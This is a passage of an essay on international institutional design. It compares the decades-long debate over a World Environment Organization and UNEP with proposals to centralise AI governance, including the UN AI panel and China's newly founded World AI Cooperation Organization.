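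Members reviewed the arrangement in 2013 and 2017 and kept it, so they presumably found it useful. Its effect on pollution is much harder to establish, because shared administration did not change what the treaties require. It also left their voting rules unchanged. Listing a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention still requires consensus, and a few countries have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos. Oberthür and Gehring's theory would predict this, because shared administration leaves the veto in place.

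*Clustering Assessment* (Wehrli, 2012) still described the wider treaty system as inconsistent and lacking a common direction. Proposals for more clustering returned in 2025, when the UN was short of money. The chemicals conventions are an encouraging precedent for sharing administration, but a poor guide to whether clustering can settle disputes between governments.

Calls for a full agency also continue. Arthur Dahl, a former senior UNEP official, co-wrote the Global Challenges Foundation's 2021 proposal. Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Power of Formation* (2023) argues that a global organisation would make participation more inclusive. That argument is harder to make now that every UN member sits in UNEP's assembly, at least for participation by states.

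No World Environment Organization has ever existed, so neither side could test its predictions directly. Supporters based their case on the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization and the WTO, while critics cited stalled negotiations and treaties that worked well without a central body.

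## What does this history say about centralising AI governance?

Artificial intelligence had no equivalent of UNEP when Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), whether the field needed a single international organisation. UN agencies for labour, telecommunications, shipping and aviation had each begun some work on AI. Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States vetoed it in the G7 and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

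Cihon and colleagues used the record of older regimes, mainly in trade and the environment, to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a central body for AI, but they did not propose a design for one. Such a body might cover only the riskiest uses, such as autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyberwarfare, or it might govern the computing hardware that all advanced AI needs.

### Six considerations

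Political power and efficiency are two arguments for centralising AI governance. A strong central body can influence states and other organisations. The WTO, for example, made environmental negotiators so wary of breaking its rules that they kept trade measures out of their treaties. A central AI body could also employ forecasters and act on their warnings across the whole field. Centralisation is also more efficient, because every separate institution needs its own secretariat, meetings and experts. Machine-learning specialists are in high demand, and civil society groups can't afford to follow simultaneous meetings around the world.

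Slowness and brittleness count against centralisation. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round needed 91 months. Once a central institution exists, it may struggle to adapt, as the International Labour Organization did in the 1990s. Lobbyists may also find a single institution easier to capture, although a patchwork has a similar problem, since only powerful actors can send people to every forum. Cihon and colleagues don't think brittleness is inevitable. Expiry dates, scheduled renegotiation and modules that states can add later would all help to reduce it.

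The trade-off between broad participation and strict rules also counts against a central body. Strict rules drive states away, so rules that every state accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the US president could join without Senate approval. The United States has since left the agreement twice. An alternative is to let a smaller group of important states start with the parts of an agreement they can accept.

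Forum shopping could favour either side, depending on the design. Rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But when talks on anti-personnel mines stalled in a UN forum, campaigners and sympathetic governments left and negotiated a ban, the Ottawa Treaty, elsewhere.

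It is also unclear whether centralisation would improve policy coordination. One organisation can prevent conflicting mandates, but separate ones sometimes organise themselves, as many trade agreements did over decades before they came together in the WTO.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective organisation could stand in the way of better efforts, and a public failure could discredit the next proposal. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and advised monitoring it in three ways:

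- **Conflict:** do the principles and rules of different institutions contradict each other?
- **Coordination:** are the institutions taking steps to complement each other?
- **Catalyst:** are they filling gaps that no institution covers?

They suggested surveying experts, mapping the links between institutions and using software to find contradictions in official documents. The OECD's AI observatory or the UN's Chief Executives Board could review the results.

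### What they took from the environment

Three pieces of evidence come from environmental governance. Treaties do not have to defer to UNEP when they overlap or compete, which has led to turf wars and contradictory policies. There are so many agreements that even rich countries find the travel, reporting and implementation burdensome. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged industry to adopt hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases.

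The division between treaties probably explains some of the delay in dealing with HFCs, but not all of it. Members of the Montreal Protocol dealt with the problem themselves through the Kigali Amendment, which they adopted in October 2016 (Cihon and colleagues give 2015) and which reduces HFCs over several decades. Micronesia and Mauritius had proposed a similar step seven years earlier, in 2009. India, among others, objected that HFCs belonged under the climate convention, an argument that would have been harder to make inside a single organisation. But India also worried about the cost of replacing the gases in air conditioners, and no reorganisation would have removed that cost.

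This 2020 paper cites two contributions to the debate over a World Environment Organization but never names the proposals themselves. It cites Calestous Juma for its warning that centralisation can use up political attention and move discussions away from experienced bodies, and Daniel Esty and Maria Ivanova for its points about cost and participation. A later article by the same three researchers, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), again draws on environmental, trade and security regimes and reaches much the same conclusion.

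In their conference paper, Cihon and colleagues mostly discuss whether centralisation would be wise, and use Kyoto and the Uruguay Round to show that it can be slow. The environmental case shows that it can also fail entirely, since advocates of an environmental agency campaigned on and off for four decades without getting even the mild version. For anyone proposing a powerful AI organisation, ending up with no organisation is at least as realistic a danger as ending up with a badly designed one.

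UNEP is a partial test of the warning about lock-in. Governments chose a modest legal form for it in 1972 and reaffirmed that choice forty years later, which supports the fear that a weak central body will last. But UNEP did not block better efforts. States negotiated the Montreal Protocol under its auspices and created other institutions whenever they wanted them, so there is less support for the fear that a weak central body will stop everything else.

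### The AI institutions of late 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess research without prescribing policy. The dialogue, a forum for governments and other participants, held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. The General Assembly created both bodies by resolution, as it did UNEP.

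In November 2026, António Guterres called for a framework with independent oversight, which would go well beyond the panel and the dialogue. But a Secretary-General can only propose such a framework, and his term ends in December.

China has gone furthest in building a formal organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes the body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026).

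WAICO's founders are mostly developing countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, along with Russia. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists the first 37. The United States, Japan, India and every EU member state are absent. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founders, according to 曹 and 孙's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

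The organisation is not yet fully in operation. Its agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and China's was the first. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the Chinese legislature voted for ratification on 6 November.

On paper, the new organisation has much of what reformers wanted for UNEP: its own treaty, its own members and annual contributions set by an agreed scale. It may also accept money from companies and individuals if its Council approves. The Council decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two thirds of all members, so if all 38 founders joined, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of those could carry a decision. These rules would give China no veto, but it will presumably have a lot of informal influence as host and initiator.

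The Chinese organisation's functions are much more modest than its legal form. Magliveras lists training and other help building AI capacity, matching members that need technology with members that can supply it, encouraging open-source development, and aligning strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions involves inspecting or punishing members, and the organisation covers only civilian AI. Much of the debate over UNEP was about whether it should become an agency, but the Chinese organisation shows that such a legal status can come with only modest functions.

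It also shows that a group of willing states can found an organisation without the United States. China went from proposal to signing in about a year. Its task was easier than France's with UNEP because it wasn't trying to take over an existing UN body and so didn't need the General Assembly's agreement. Unlike France, China also offered its partners technology and training.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposes all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Biden administration was more open to treaties and in 2024 signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Canada, Japan and Israel have also signed it, and the EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention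 on Artificial Intelligence*.

The monitoring that Cihon and colleagues recommended has partly begun. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, describe a framework called "Anchors and Hooks" and a meeting whose participants agreed that fragmentation needs deliberate mapping and coordination. On the three tests themselves, the results so far are mixed:

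- There is little open conflict between the institutions' stated principles. The Chinese-led organisation's agreement speaks of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, which few governments would reject. Conflict between their sponsors is another matter. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argues that American, Chinese and UN models are competing and leaving states with limited capacity less room to choose.
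- On coordination, the agreement promises to promote convergence with the UN's work, and Guterres attended the signing. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Nobody has yet had time to see what this means in practice.
- Gap-filling looks worst. In 2020 the gaps included AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines that could outperform people at every task. The UN panel and the Chinese-led organisation both leave out military AI, and neither can set binding limits on advanced systems.

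*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says that people waiting for summits to produce global AI governance may wait a long time. It dates the shift away from hopes for coherent governance to 2025. That seems right about a single set of global rules, but the Chinese initiative shows that governments are still building institutions.

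### How well does the environmental case fit AI?

American opposition is the closest parallel. Kratsios objected to centralised control of AI much as American delegates had objected to a stronger UNEP. But losing the United States would do more damage to an AI regulator, which would then have no authority over many of the companies building the most advanced systems. An environmental organisation could still have helped other countries protect their own forests and rivers.

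China resisted an environmental organisation but has gone on to found an AI organisation. The change is smaller than it seems, because China preferred practical help to monitoring in the UNEP debate, and its AI organisation fits that preference.

Governments also disagree about what an AI organisation should do, probably more than they did about the environment by 2012. China emphasises access and development, the Council of Europe emphasises human rights, and others emphasise the risk of catastrophe. One body can pursue all these aims, but they require different staff, members and powers. Brazil and Europe disagreed over whether an environmental organisation should also handle development, and a similar dispute could easily arise over an AI organisation.

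Resistance to monitoring is likely to be stronger for AI than for the environment, so the environmental debate may understate the problem. States already report on emissions and trade in endangered species, and outsiders can observe much environmental damage themselves. Checking an AI developer may require access to its models, data centres and security arrangements, which are commercial secrets and sometimes military ones. Cihon and colleagues note that technologically superior states have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a cyberwarfare convention.

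The main difference in AI's favour is that an organisation founded now would have much less to merge. Reformers of environmental governance faced almost 500 agreements, while AI has only a few dedicated institutions, most of them new. This advantage will shrink as the Shanghai headquarters hires staff and other bodies expand. It is also smaller than it looks, because the UN's agencies for telecommunications, labour and aviation already have their own AI programmes and will want to keep them.

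The effect of concentration is harder to assess. Almost every country contributes to environmental damage, while a few firms, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most advanced AI. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover much of the danger without a negotiation among 193 states. Kennan's small club of industrial countries was poorly suited to protecting forests and fisheries, but a similar club might work better for advanced AI.

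But Cihon and colleagues say central regimes for new technologies are hard to create when stakes are very unequal or when there are large gaps in expertise between states and industry. The few countries that could make an AI agreement work also have the most to lose from it. A small club would also leave out the poorer countries that the Chinese-led organisation says it wants to serve.

AI seems to change too quickly for treaties that take as long to negotiate as environmental ones. The basic chemistry of HFCs did not change during the seven years before the Kigali Amendment, whereas AI systems have changed greatly since 2020. A treaty that listed particular techniques or thresholds could be out of date before it entered into force.

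That is an argument against fixed rules more than against a permanent organisation. An AI treaty could let a technical body update its limits by majority vote, as members of the Montreal Protocol can. But governments would have to trust that body before they knew what it would decide, and the United States and China currently seem unlikely to do so.

### The best case for a central body

In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argues for a much stronger organisation. A developer in one country can release a model everywhere within seconds, so companies can move to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules while others face contradictory ones. Huang wants a treaty body that sets binding safety standards for high-risk uses, monitors compliance and shares technology with poorer countries. It would start with a framework convention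 and add protocols as states agreed to them, which would partly address the worry about brittleness.

The design borrows from civil aviation, where a state that departs from the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards has to notify the organisation. Huang attributes much of the standards' near-universal adoption to this publicity. An AI body with no power to punish governments could still ask them to report where their safety rules differ from a common standard. Biermann and Simonis wanted something similar for the environment.

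Huang calls the proposed body the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Eight days before the article appeared, states had signed an agreement creating an organisation with that name, but the two bodies have little else in common. None of the functions listed in the agreement would let the real organisation monitor compliance. It could add powers over time, but members that joined because it required little of them might then leave.

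The case for a central body is strongest when its remit is narrow. Juma's objection that the task was too broad applies equally to an agency for all of AI, which would deal with medical devices, cars, copyright and weapons. It is weaker against an organisation for only the most capable systems, because there are few developers, the technical questions are related and a failure could harm countries that had no say. Such a remit is close to the "set of coherent issues" for which Cihon and colleagues thought centralisation could be beneficial.

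The history of trade governance shows that an early failure need not be final. In 1948 governments signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, but it never took effect because the US Congress didn't approve it. They carried on with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was meant to be provisional and had only a small secretariat. The WTO replaced it in 1995. Someone assessing the prospects of a world trade organisation in 1972, when governments founded UNEP, would probably have been too pessimistic.

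Cihon and colleagues give the WTO a little too much credit when they say equal treatment of trading partners became the bedrock of trade under it. That norm was already the first article of the GATT in 1947. Countries had followed common rules for decades, and had much to gain from one another's markets, before they accepted a powerful organisation. AI governance has no such record yet. If trade is the model, the next step would be a modest agreement that the leading powers keep, and an organisation would come later.

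Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the WTO also had American support, and suggest that it may simply have expressed American power. Events after that support weakened bear this out. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019. Since then, a country that loses a case has often been able to keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing "into the void", to a body that cannot hear the appeal.
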